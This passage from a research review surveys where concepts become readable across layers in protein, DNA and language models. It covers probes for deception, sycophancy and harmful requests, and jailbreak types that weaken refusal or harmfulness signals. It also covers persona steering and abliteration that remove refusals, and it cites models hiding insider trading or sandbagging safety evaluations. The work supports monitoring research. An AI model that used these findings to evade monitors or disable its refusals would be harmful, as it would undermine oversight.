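Scores for related tasks on the same proteins follow similar patterns across layers. Scores for recognising membrane proteins had a 0.98 correlation with those for assigning proteins to ten parts of the cell. The correlation was 0.85 for melting temperature and species, and 0.68 for two versions of the fluorescence task. A harder version of a task therefore doesn't necessarily need a deeper layer. Each pair shares its proteins and much of its biology, so these correlations can't establish whether the proteins or the biology determines the best depth.

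Since no rule predicts the layer, Joeres and colleagues wrote PLMSommelier, a tool that measures it. The tool takes 15% of the labelled data, trains a simple probe on every layer, and repeats this with five random samples. If several layers score within 2% of the best, it chooses the shallowest. It then deletes all later layers and returns the shortened model. In tests on ESM-2 models, 15% of the data was enough to find a layer with at least 95% of the best performance. The shortened models ran up to six times as fast as the full ones, and their files were 42% smaller on average. On some tasks they also scored up to 37% higher than the full model's last layer.

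### What neurons and features respond to

Probes test for properties that researchers choose in advance. Other studies start from parts of the network and find out which proteins activate them.

In *Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models*, Banerjee, Martinez and colleagues (2025) labelled every neuron in three sizes of ESM-2. For each neuron, they collected the proteins that activated it most strongly and had a small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, describe in one sentence what those proteins had in common. They then searched the descriptions for nine terms and counted the matches in each sixth of the network.

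Neurons for chemical properties such as charge were most common in early layers. Neurons for structural patterns such as helices peaked slightly in the middle and remained common later. Neurons for functions such as DNA repair were concentrated near the end, most clearly in the two smaller models, which have 6 and 12 layers. In the 36-layer model, all three groups were more spread out.

Joeres and colleagues did not find the steady progression from simple to complex properties that these counts suggest. Counting neurons is a different measurement, because a property can be easy to read from a layer even if no single neuron specialises in it. The counts also depend on a few search terms and on descriptions that the researchers themselves say may be oversimplified or invented. Their examples include a neuron in layer 1 of the 12-layer model that responds to flagellins, the proteins of the bacterial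 flagellum, so some early neurons already track a specific kind of protein.

A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers study features found by sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to approximate a layer's activation vector by combining a few entries from a large dictionary. These entries, called features, are directions in the activations, and researchers hope each has one meaning. *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models* (2025), a review, describes a study by Adams and colleagues in which features for particular protein families were most prominent in early to middle layers and less prominent in later ones. This agrees with the homology results and conflicts with the idea of a simple progression towards function at the output.

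Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, compared layers directly in the six-layer ESM-2 8M. They trained a dictionary of 10,240 features for each layer and tested whether the local shape of a protein's backbone predicts where a feature is active. On their score, chance is about 0.01 and 1 is perfect:

| Layer | Features with a significant link to local shape | Linked features that score above 0.3 | Database families in the comparison |
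|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (33%) | 84% | 5% | 120 |
| 4 (67%) | 93% | 18% | 578 |
| 6 (100%) | 94% | 8% | 45 |

Weak links to shape became more common with depth, up to the last layer, but strong links were most common at layer 4. This resembles the pattern for superfamilies, where some information remains in the last layer but is less prominent there.

Setlur and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these features. ESM-2's activations can be used to predict which residues lie close together in the folded protein. When they removed features at layer 4, these predictions often shifted in the way the feature's description implied, and shifted more than when they removed comparable features. They intervened only at that layer, so the result doesn't show where the effect is strongest. The model is also very small, and most of the protein structures came from AlphaFold, another AI system,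 rather than from laboratory measurements.

Much larger models often have a dictionary for only one layer. ESMC-6B, a protein model with 6 billion parameters and 80 layers, has one at layer 60 (75%). Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* that GPT-5 described all of the dictionary's 16,384 features. These include 3,096 for structural motifs, 1,189 for catalytic function and 967 for unusual composition, so the same layer has features for both simple and complex properties.

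Hu and colleagues used these features to classify enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions. A linear classifier chose the right one of 161 subclasses 79% of the time, against 57% for a classifier based on three-letter pieces of the sequence. They also tested whether the features transfer to new subclasses by leaving an entire subclass out of training, then predicting which of seven broad classes its members belong to. The classifier was right 48% of the time, compared with 27% for the three-letter pieces and 14% for chance. Layer 60 therefore represents something about chemical function that applies to unfamiliar enzymes, though other layers might represent it better.

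### DNA models and the problem of composition

DNA language models process sequences of four letters, A, C, G and T, which stand for the building blocks of DNA. Researchers have published less about the individual layers of these models and often use only the last layer.

Datta, Shatabda and Rahman (2026), in *Frozen but Not Always Accessible*, compared probes on unchanged DNA models with fine-tuned models. For promoters, the stretches of DNA where the cell starts to read a gene, the probes achieved 95 to 100% of the fine-tuned score across the four models compared. For splice sites, the points where the cell cuts and rejoins a gene's message, they achieved only 60 to 88%. These percentages are approximate because many of the fine-tuned scores came from other publications. Datta and colleagues conclude that information about such local details is partly present in intermediate layers or in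 the vectors of single tokens, but that probes can't always recover it from the final averaged vector.

A model can do well on a DNA task using simple sequence composition, so high accuracy does not show that it has learned an abstraction. *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition* (Civale, Bagdanov and Magi, 2026) compared five models with counts of each possible six-letter word in a sequence. These counts outperformed the last layer of Evo2-1B on 52 of 57 classification tasks. A classifier given both the counts and Evo2-1B's activations did worse on average than one given the counts alone.

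Another model, NTv3, did improve on the counts, in 46 of the 57 tasks. Civale and colleagues also rearranged each sequence without changing any of its six-letter counts. Probes on NTv3 became less accurate, even after retraining, so they had relied on the order of the letters as well as composition. All of these tests used final layers. Evo2-1B's final layer has to predict one of four letters, so an intermediate layer might have done better.

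### Probes for resistance and virulence genes

These questions bear directly on safety in biosecurity, the effort to prevent harm from dangerous organisms. One approach is to search the mixed DNA in environmental samples for genes of concern. In *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*, Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (2026) tested whether activation probes could help. They trained probes on Evo 2, an autoregressive DNA model, to recognise genes that make bacteria resistant to antimicrobial drugs and genes that help bacteria cause disease (virulence genes).

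All the probes read layer 26 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter version, about 81% of the way through. Guntoro and colleagues chose this layer because it already had a feature dictionary, whose features responded to basic elements such as protein-coding DNA. The choice was reasonable for a first test, but they report no results for any other layer, so there is no evidence that layer 26 is the best one. The protein results show that the best depth is hard to guess.

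| Target | Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance genes | Linear | 0.888 |
| Resistance genes | Attention | 0.977 |
| Resistance genes in simulated short fragments | Linear | 0.898 |
| Virulence genes | Linear | 0.833 |
| Resistance-related prompts behind AI-generated sequences | Linear | 0.599 |

The linear probe scores every letter and averages the scores over the region. The attention probe learns to give more weight to informative letters. Each region contained a gene and up to 2,000 letters on either side, so a plain average may dilute the signal from the gene. One probe was also trained with labels for each letter and the other with labels for the whole region, so the gap between 0.888 and 0.977 can't be attributed to attention alone.

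To rule out shortcuts, Guntoro and colleagues paired almost every resistance gene with a harmless gene from the same genome that had a similar length and a similar share of the letters G and C. No genome appeared in both the training and the test data. Probes for five individual drug classes also distinguished each class from the others, with an AUROC of at least 0.989. But the matching did not cover the frequencies of longer letter sequences, and they report no comparison with counts of six-letter sequences. Such counts did well against Evo2-1B, so some of the probes' accuracy could come from composition.

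The test sets also contained equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Genes of concern would be much rarer in a real sample, so even a probe with a high AUROC could raise many false alarms for each true detection. Guntoro and colleagues propose the probes as an inexpensive first screen and say that tests on real samples are still needed.

### Unfamiliar and AI-designed sequences

A screen also has to work on sequences unlike those in a model's training data. Joeres and colleagues compared familiar proteins with proteins from environmental samples that had less than 30% sequence identity to any entry in UniProt, the main protein database. Early layers predicted residues about equally well in both groups, but deeper layers improved much more on the familiar proteins. Similarly, the best layer in vision models moves earlier when images are corrupted. Both results suggest that later layers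 depend more on the training data, although the protein experiment measured only residue prediction, not detection of a property such as function.

The results for designed proteins are mixed. Probes predicted the activity of AI-designed lysozymes, a kind of enzyme, poorly at every layer, though this may reflect a lack of data, since the dataset had only 190 sequences. For designed versions of another enzyme, chorismate mutase, probes did about as well as for natural ones. On small designed proteins, probes did much better when their training data included many close variants. Joeres and colleagues conclude that having similar sequences in the probe's training data matters more than having them in the model's.

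Evo 2's low score of 0.599 on AI-generated DNA is also hard to interpret. The labels record whether the prompt that produced a sequence was related to drug resistance, and no one has established whether the sequences themselves have that function. The probe may have missed a real property, or many of the labels may be wrong.

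## At what depth do safety-relevant concepts become readable in language models?

For most concepts that matter for oversight, the published layers come from studies that each examined one concept in one model using its own method. In October 2026, Bajwa and Poesio applied a single method to deception, sycophancy and high stakes in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B. At every layer, they averaged the activations over the tokens where the concept should appear, scored examples with the mean-difference direction, and measured the AUROC by five-fold cross-validation. They chose the earliest layer that reached the highest AUROC and trained all further probes for that concept at that layer.

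The choice of layer therefore depends only on the training examples. Bajwa and Poesio also tested the probes on quite different data, but only at the chosen layer, so probes at another layer might have transferred better.

### Deception

The deception probe was trained on 306 true facts, each in two versions. The system prompt (the instructions before a conversation) says that the assistant is honest in one version and deceptive in the other. The user then asks for the fact, and the reply breaks off five words before the end, as in "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". Training used only the model's activations on the reply tokens. Because these tokens are identical in both versions, any difference in the activations must come from the system prompt through attention.

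The AUROC was at least 0.996 from layer 11 to layer 20 (34 to 63% depth) and 1.000 at layers 12 and 13, so Bajwa and Poesio chose layer 12 (38%). A score this high is possible without a concept of deception, because the reply's tokens might only encode that the system prompt contained the word "deceptive".

Results on other data were mixed. In a set of 54 examples called AI Liar, a sales assistant tells a customer who is allergic to cotton that a T-shirt contains none. The reply is the same in both versions, and the system prompt determines whether it is true. The best probe reached 0.992. In the 742 examples of Roleplaying, a character with a reason to lie answers either honestly or dishonestly. For example, a student blames a late assignment on a grandmother's surgery. The best probe reached only 0.706 on this set, and at a threshold that falsely flags 1% of honest replies, it caught 8%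 of the lies. The probe at layer 12 seems to detect deceptive framing much better than lies.

Bajwa and Poesio took their training design from a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research. That study trained deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on cases where a model hides insider trading or deliberately underperforms in a safety evaluation. Its probe at layer 22 of 80 (28%) reached 0.964 on Roleplaying, so a probe trained on instructed deception can recognise the lies in Roleplaying, at least in a larger model.

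### Sycophancy

Bajwa and Poesio trained the sycophancy probe on their dialogues with professors. The best layer was 19 (59% depth), with a cross-validated AUROC of 0.940. The best probe scored 0.976 on new dialogues from the same subjects and 0.879 on dialogues about arithmetic, a subject absent from its training data.

The arithmetic score of 0.879 is less impressive than it looks, because a probe that detected only whether the assistant agrees with the user could score nearly as high. Such a probe would rank every sycophantic reply above the 71% of candid replies that disagree and tie with the 29% that agree honestly, for an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855, if the arithmetic dialogues contain the same share of honest agreement. The score of 0.976 on familiar subjects is well above 0.855, so the probe does seem to distinguish sycophancy from honest agreement there. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge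 that they did not directly compare sycophantic replies with honest agreements, which would settle whether the probe can tell them apart.

The choice of layer 19 also depends on averaging over the reply. These replies follow a template and differ mainly in the final word, which the average dilutes. The best probe used only the last token, and a different layer may be best for that token.

### High stakes

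In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise high-stakes conversations. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, such as a plea for help assessing whether a dam will fail. Early versions relied on telltale words, so the researchers had GPT-4o invent situations first and then write varied messages for each. They also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could label too easily.

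Cross-validated probe accuracy rose until layer 30 of 80 (38% of the network's depth) and then declined slowly. McKenzie and colleagues used layer 31 (39%), based on an earlier experiment. They tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical notes, mental health posts and conversations between people and chatbots. The mean AUROC was above 0.91, comparable to separate language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters trained for the task. At a false alarm rate of 1%, however, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language model 55%. These figures are probably higher than they would be in use, because ambiguous conversations had been dropped from the test data.

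Probes that used every token did best, while a probe that used only the last token did consistently badly. Whether the stakes are high often depends on the whole conversation. Some errors suggest that the probe still relied partly on individual words. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food order through emergency exit doors, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency".

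Bajwa and Poesio trained probes on a sample of the same data and found that layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B (63% depth) worked best, with a cross-validated AUROC of 0.949. On the chatbot conversations, their best probe reached 0.774, compared with about 0.96 for the 70-billion-parameter model. They suggest that scale explains the difference, but other differences, such as the smaller training sample, probably contributed. McKenzie and colleagues' average scores, which Bajwa and Poesio quote, are much closer together, at 0.887 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.916 for the larger one.

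### Harmful requests

Harmfulness is a property of the user's request, so a probe can look for it before the model writes anything. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2-7B to detect many kinds of harmful content and found high accuracy across layers. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) averaged results over several benchmarks and found that middle layers did best. Their F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, peaked at about 79%.

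In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests to find a direction for harmful intent in each of 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. Probes using these directions had a mean AUROC of 0.982 and caught 80% of harmful requests at a false alarm rate of 1%. To make the scores meaningful, Llorente-Saguer had to remove a punctuation cue. All the harmful training requests ended in a full stop and almost none of the harmless ones did, so punctuation alone separated them with an AUROC above 0.99. A probe that had learned this shortcut could have scored well at the first layers.

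The best layer depended on which tokens the probe used. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, it was layer 20 of 24 (83%) for a probe that took the highest value of each activation across the request, but layer 12 (50%) for a probe on the last token of the prompt. In Llama-3.2-1B the order was reversed, with layer 7 of 16 (44%) best for the whole request and layer 11 (69%) for the last token. The type of probe mattered too. On requests without chat formatting, mean-difference probes fell below 0.80 between layers 2 and 20 in the Qwen2.5 models, while probes that compared only the angles of the activation vectors stayed above 0.95. Harmfulness therefore appeared to fade in the middle of the network only when measured with mean-difference probes.

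### Do more complex concepts appear later?

| Concept | Model | Layer | Relative depth | Test data | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 of 32 | 38% | AI Liar | 0.992 |
| Deception | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 of 32 | 38% | Roleplaying | 0.706 |
| Deception | Llama-3.3-70B | 22 of 80 | 28% | Roleplaying | 0.964 |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 19 of 32 | 59% | Arithmetic dialogues | 0.879 |
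| High stakes | Llama-3.1-8B | 20 of 32 | 63% | Chatbot conversations | 0.774 |
| High stakes | Llama-3.3-70B | 31 of 80 | 39% | Chatbot conversations | about 0.96 |
| Harmful request | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20 of 24 | 83% | Five sets of requests | 0.982 |
| Harmful request | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 18 of 24 | 75% | Five sets of requests | 0.990 |
| Harmful request | Llama-3.2-1B | 7 of 16 | 44% | Five sets of requests | 0.992 |
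| Harmful request | Gemma-3-1B | 15 of 26 | 58% | Five sets of requests | 0.996 |

These scores show only that a probe can read the concept at that layer, not that the model uses it.

Bajwa and Poesio propose that more complex concepts become readable in later layers. Their deception examples differ in a single instruction, while sycophancy depends on both the reply and the truth of the user's claim, and high stakes depend on the whole situation. They cite Marks and Tegmark's finding that a direction for truth emerges in later layers when statements are structurally more complex, and a 2025 study by Vennemeyer and colleagues in which sycophantic and honest agreement separated only around the middle of the network. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the layer chosen for deception is again earlier than the one for high stakes, although different groups chose the two layers.

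The proposal is plausible, but three concepts in one model are very little evidence for it. Sycophancy and high stakes are only one layer apart, so the data effectively show one early concept and two later ones. Bajwa and Poesio also offered complexity as an explanation after seeing which layers the concepts appeared in, and with so few concepts, it is easy to find a property that fits the order.

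The rule for choosing the layer exaggerates the difference because it takes the earliest of the best-scoring layers. It picked layer 12 for deception, but deception was still almost perfectly readable up to layer 20, the best layer for high stakes. The results support the claim that deception is readable earlier than the other two concepts, but give little reason to think it is more readable at layer 12 than at layer 19.

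The datasets also differ in length, with the high-stakes probe averaging over a median of 58 tokens and the deception probe over six. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the sycophantic replies are short too. The contrast between examples may matter more, since two examples that differ only in the word "honest" or "deceptive" could be easy to separate at an early layer, however complex deception is in general. The lies in Roleplaying are more complex, but Bajwa and Poesio did not measure which layer reads them best. For sycophancy and high stakes, steering also had the most effect at layers well before the best probe layers, which suggests that something related to these concepts is present earlier.

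In protein models, a harder version of a task did not necessarily need a deeper layer. To test this fairly in language models, researchers would vary the complexity of one concept, keep the length and wording similar, and predict in advance the order in which the versions become readable across layers. Deception would suit this test well because it can be as simple as obeying an instruction to lie or as complex as inventing an excuse that fits a motive.

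### Harmfulness and refusal

A model may recognise that a request is harmful and still comply. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues identified a direction in chat models' activations that controls refusal. Removing it stops a model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Researchers often used the same direction to measure harmfulness. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) showed that harmfulness and refusal have different directions.

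Researchers compared chat models' activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the few fixed formatting tokens that follow it and mark where the reply should begin. When they left out the formatting tokens, the models refused far less often, which suggested that refusal forms there. At the last token of the request, activations for harmful requests that the model accepted were closest to those for other harmful requests. At the last formatting token, they were closest to those for other accepted requests. The activations had therefore grouped by harmfulness at the first position and by the model's coming decision at the second, only a few tokens later. In Llama 2, the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions was around 0.1, so they were almost perpendicular.

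These results show only what can be read. To get causal evidence, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. The model normally answers "No" for a request to make a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

The result for the harmfulness direction is good evidence that this direction affects the model's judgement. The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret because "No" is a word of refusal, and Zhao and colleagues agree, in reply to a reader's question, that the refusal direction may directly prompt such words. If so, the answer would stay at "No" even if the model's judgement of the request had changed.

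*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) later repeated the test and reports mixed results. The harmfulness direction reversed 33% of answers in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed 23% at first, but none in a stricter version that matched the strength of the vectors and included random directions as a control.

Models without a working refusal mechanism provide further evidence that the representation of harmfulness is separate from refusal. Llorente-Saguer included "abliterated" models, in which other developers had removed the refusal direction from the weights. Probes detected harmful requests about as well in these models as in the originals, with AUROCs within 0.003.

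The similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions also changes with depth. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computed both directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The directions were most similar around layer 12 (38% of the network's depth) and least similar between layers 20 and 28 (63 to 88%), and they were nearly perpendicular at layer 27 (84%). Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern.

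Both directions come from the same comparison of harmful with harmless prompts, but at different tokens. The formatting token may have received the information that the request is harmful by layer 12, with later layers using it to prepare a particular reply. That would fit how language models convert abstractions into preferences for words in the layers near the output. It also means that a probe at layer 12 can't easily distinguish a request the model represents as harmful from one it is about to refuse, whereas a probe in the later layers could.

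Chua and colleagues then examined three kinds of jailbreak, or prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. At layer 27, successful prompts that told the model to play an unrestricted character weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. Prompts that reworded the request weakened the harmfulness signal but left the refusal signal intact, and prompts that disguised the request as computer code weakened both. While the model was writing its answer, the harmfulness signal was strong again for the first two kinds and moderate for the third. A monitor that checked only the request would therefore have missed some attacks that a monitor on the reply could catch.

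These measurements show what can be read from the model, but a readable signal doesn't necessarily affect its behavior. In one of them, the reworded requests activated the refusal direction at layer 27, yet the model complied. The signal either was too weak or came too late to change the reply.

### What refusal depends on

If harmfulness and refusal are separate, a model could base refusal on harmfulness alone or on a broader moral assessment. Reblitz-Richardson tested this with pairs of similarly worded requests, such as planning to embezzle an employer's funds and planning to manage them honestly. The method was to copy part of the activations at the last token before the reply from one request's run into the other's, then measure the change along the refusal direction.

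The copied part consisted of up to 16 directions related to moral content. A value of 1 means that copying these directions had the same effect as copying everything. As a comparison, Reblitz-Richardson measured the effect on a direction for moral judgement, which distinguishes approval from disapproval, and the effect on refusal of copying only a single harm direction:

| Model | Effect of moral directions on refusal | Effect of moral directions on judgement | Effect of harm direction on refusal |
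|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 |

In OLMo-3, copying more than three moral directions further increased the effect on judgement but not on refusal. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in this model depends on its knowledge of harm and little of its other moral knowledge. In Llama-3.1-8B, at layer 12 (38% depth), the moral directions affected refusal about as much as judgement, and the harm direction alone recovered less. Qwen2.5-7B fell between the two, but 19 pairs of requests were too few to place it with confidence.

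This evidence is causal, but it concerns an internal direction, not whether the model refused. It is also less certain than it appears in the table. OLMo-3 refuses only about 17% of the most harmful requests in the test, so it is an unusual model for studying refusal. With 42 pairs, a bootstrap interval for the difference between judgement and refusal in that model still included zero. The difference between OLMo-3 and Llama is large enough to be interesting, but it doesn't explain why one has a broader basis for refusal, because the models differ in training data, training method and much else.

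For a fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, the evidence on what refusal depends on is only correlational. Its refusal direction resembles the harm direction (a cosine of 0.49 while the model reasons) more than other moral content (0.13). A separate, very small experiment changed the model's behaviour by inserting arguments into the reasoning it writes before replying. The model refused in all seven cases where the argument said a harmless request was dangerous, and complied in six of the ten where it said a harmful request was acceptable.

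The models also seem to determine refusal at different depths. In Llama, replacing a harmful request's activations with those of its harmless counterpart reduced the refusal signal in earlier layers, but had no clear effect by layer 16 (50% depth). In OLMo-3, the same replacement still reduced the signal at the layer where Reblitz-Richardson measured refusal. A researcher who intervened only at layer 16 could therefore wrongly conclude that refusal in Llama doesn't depend on whether a request is harmless, when earlier layers had already used that information.

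### Refusal and the assistant's persona

The character that a model adopts can override refusal. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) extracted a direction for a compliant persona by comparing activations under instructions to be compliant and instructions not to be. Adding this direction at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B (63% depth) reduced the refusal rate on 313 forbidden requests from 97.4% to 1.6%, but only 42% of the replies complied, while 56% were incoherent or otherwise broken. In Qwen2.5-7B, the refusal rate fell from 69.0% to 31.9%.

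The persona and refusal directions are only weakly opposed, with a cosine of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so the persona direction does not simply cancel the refusal direction. Adding the refusal direction at layer 14 (44% depth in Llama) did not restore refusals. Adding it at layer 22 (69% depth) restored them to 42.8% in Llama, and adding it at both layers 22 and 24 restored them to 65.5%.

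Zhong and Li then kept the compliant persona but removed its direction from the activations at a single layer:

| Layer of removal | Refusal in Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Refusal in Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1.9% (56% depth) | 28.1% (64% depth) |
| 20 | 96.8% (63%) | 67.1% (71%) |
| 22 | 85.9% (69%) | 75.7% (79%) |
| 24 | 49.8% (75%) | 38.3% (86%) |

Removing a random direction at layer 22 had almost no effect. Zhong and Li conclude that the model first computes refusal, and that a persona then controls, in late layers (around 20 to 22), whether the model expresses it.

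The experiment shows that adding a persona direction can make a model stop refusing, but it is weaker evidence of where this normally happens, because Zhong and Li always added the direction at layer 20. Removing it at layer 18 could not have restored refusals because it had not yet been added, and removing it at layer 20 simply undid the change. The results at layers 22 and 24 are more informative. In Llama, removing the direction at layer 24 failed to recover about half of the refusals, so the layers in between had already passed on the persona's effect in some other form. Finding where a persona acts in ordinary use would require producing it with a system prompt and then removing the direction at each layer in turn.

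By layer 16, changing the content of the request may no longer affect Llama's refusal signal, but the result shows that applying a strong enough vector at layer 20 can still prevent the refusal.

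## Which layers should probes and monitors read?

The best layers for safety-relevant concepts range from 28% to 83% of a network's depth. The choice of layer matters for a monitor only if the other layers are clearly worse, and past the early layers they often aren't.

### A long plateau

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, trained probes at ten depths in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The probes had to recognise whether an answer is true, whether a customer's review is positive, and whether a factual question is "unknown", meaning that the model gets it right in none of six attempts. All of them read the last token's vector. Averaged over the three models, the AUROC rose quickly and then levelled off:

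| Relative depth | Layer (of 32 / of 48) | Truthfulness | Sentiment | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 4 / 6 | 0.860 | 0.875 | 0.732 |
| 25% | 8 / 12 | 0.914 | 0.933 | 0.897 |
| 37.5% | 12 / 18 | 0.948 | 0.971 | 0.927 |
| 44% | 14 / 21 | 0.963 | 0.974 | 0.931 |
| 50% | 16 / 24 | 0.965 | 0.974 | 0.934 |
| 62.5% | 20 / 30 | 0.956 | 0.969 | 0.932 |
| 87.5% | 28 / 42 | 0.944 | 0.962 | 0.926 |

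The AUROC for a given model and concept varied by less than 0.03 across layers from 37.5% depth onwards. Sadeghi and Becker had chosen the layer at 44% depth before running the sweep. It was the best of the ten layers in three of the nine combinations of model and concept, and never more than 0.006 below the best. The gap stayed within 0.006 when they chose the probe on one half of the test data and scored it on the other.

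The kind of probe mattered much more than the layer. Sadeghi and Becker used a family of directions

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

where Σ is the covariance within each class, which records how much examples of the same class vary in each direction. The probe gives less weight to directions with a lot of such variation. A large λ weakens this correction until only the mean-difference direction remains. At 44% depth, the best setting reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 for truthfulness and sentiment, while the plain mean difference reached only 0.60 to 0.89. A sweep that uses mean-difference probes, like Bajwa and Poesio's, may therefore exaggerate the differences between layers. A low score may only mean that unrelated variation is large at that layer.

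The choice of tokens also mattered more than the choice of layer within the plateau. Using the highest score over all tokens instead of the last token's score lowered the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.10, probably in part because Sadeghi and Becker fitted the direction only to last tokens.

### Where a mid-depth layer may not be enough

The truth of a short answer and the tone of a review are fairly simple properties. Bajwa and Poesio's best layers for sycophancy and high stakes were deeper, at 59% and 63% depth, so a probe at 44% must have scored lower, though perhaps only slightly. In Sadeghi and Becker's sweep, the "unknown" concept, which depends on the model's own knowledge, was the hardest to read in early layers. In Gemma, its AUROC fell from 0.885 at 25% depth to 0.859 at 31%, then rose to 0.929 at 37.5%. A layer just before the plateau is therefore a risky choice.

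Text unlike the training data is a bigger problem. Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, trained probes to detect harmful requests in nine models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using seven safety benchmarks. When the training and test requests came from the same benchmarks, the choice of layer again made little difference on average. The best layer, chosen on validation data, had a mean AUROC of 0.941, and the last layer had 0.933. But when they trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh, the single-layer probe's mean AUROC fell to 0.842.

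Choosing layers may also take more care in small models. The best layers Llorente-Saguer found for detecting harmful requests in such models varied widely. Sim and Park found that using many layers instead of one added 0.022 to the AUROC in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model and only 0.006 in the 70-billion-parameter one. But the gain was about 0.006 in Gemma 2 models of every size, and still 0.022 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, so size can't be the only factor.

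### Combining several layers

Sim and Park's simplest way to combine layers is to train a separate linear probe at each one, then train a second linear classifier on the resulting scores:

s = Σ_l a_l (w_l·h_l + b_l) + c

Here w_l and b_l belong to the probe at layer l, a_l is the weight of that layer's score, and c is an offset. They compared this with several other methods, averaging over the nine models:

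| Probe | AUROC, familiar benchmarks | Harmful requests caught at 5% false alarms | AUROC, unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 0.941 | 68.6% | 0.842 |
| Mean-difference scores from all layers | 0.911 | 57.4% | 0.889 |
| Linear probe scores from all layers | 0.954 | 74.7% | 0.889 |
| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 | 75.0% | 0.898 |
| Network trained on changes between layers | 0.945 | 69.4% | 0.897 |

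Combining linear probes improved AUROC by only 0.013 on familiar benchmarks, but it helped more in the conditions a monitor would face. At a 5% false alarm rate, the combined probe caught six percentage points more of the harmful requests, and its AUROC was 0.047 higher on an unseen benchmark.

Reading more layers isn't enough by itself. Mean-difference scores from all layers did worse than a single well-trained probe on familiar benchmarks but better on unseen ones, and the kind of probe seems to be part of the reason. Sim and Park measured separation in the last third of the layers as the gap between harmful and harmless requests divided by the spread within each class. On the three hardest benchmarks, separation fell from 2.80 in training to 0.85 in testing for the trained linear probes, but only from 1.06 to 0.95 for the mean-difference probes. The trained probes had learned distinctions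 specific to their training data. This qualifies Sadeghi and Becker's result, because they tested on the same kinds of text they trained on.

Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, combined all tokens as well as all layers. Their probe first summarises the tokens within each layer and then combines the layer summaries. They trained it to detect toxic prompts and measured the F1 score in three models:

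| Method of combining | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed average or maximum | 73.5% | 77.4% | 73.2% |
| Learned weights | 80.5% | 79.2% | 80.9% |
| Multi-head attention | 84.5% | 86.2% | 83.8% |

A separate classifier with 780 million parameters scored 82.2% on the same prompts. But Meyoyan and Del Corro did not test the same kind of probe on a single layer, so the results don't show how much the extra layers contributed. The gain from learned weights could come mostly from picking out the right tokens. The best probe for Llama-3.2-3B dropped to 72.9% when they trained it on a different dataset.

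When the probe for this 28-layer model learned its layer weights, it spread them over layers 17 to 28 (61 to 100% depth) for toxic prompts and placed them mainly on the last two layers for harmless prompts. These weights are weak evidence about where toxicity is most readable, because neighbouring layers contain much the same information and a probe can shift weight between them with little loss of performance.

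A monitor can combine a few selected layers instead of reading all of them. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues trained a small probe at every layer of seven models and tested which reworded harmful prompts each probe could still detect. No layer's probe was reliable for every kind of rewording. In Qwen3-4B, for example, probes at early layers detected one kind of fictional framing that probes at the final layers mostly missed. Liu and colleagues therefore kept the layers with accurate probes, discarded those whose probes succeeded and failed on the same rewordings as a layer already chosen, and trained one classifier on the rest. For the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B, they selected layers 1, 3, 6, 8, 14 and 20 (4 to 71% depth).

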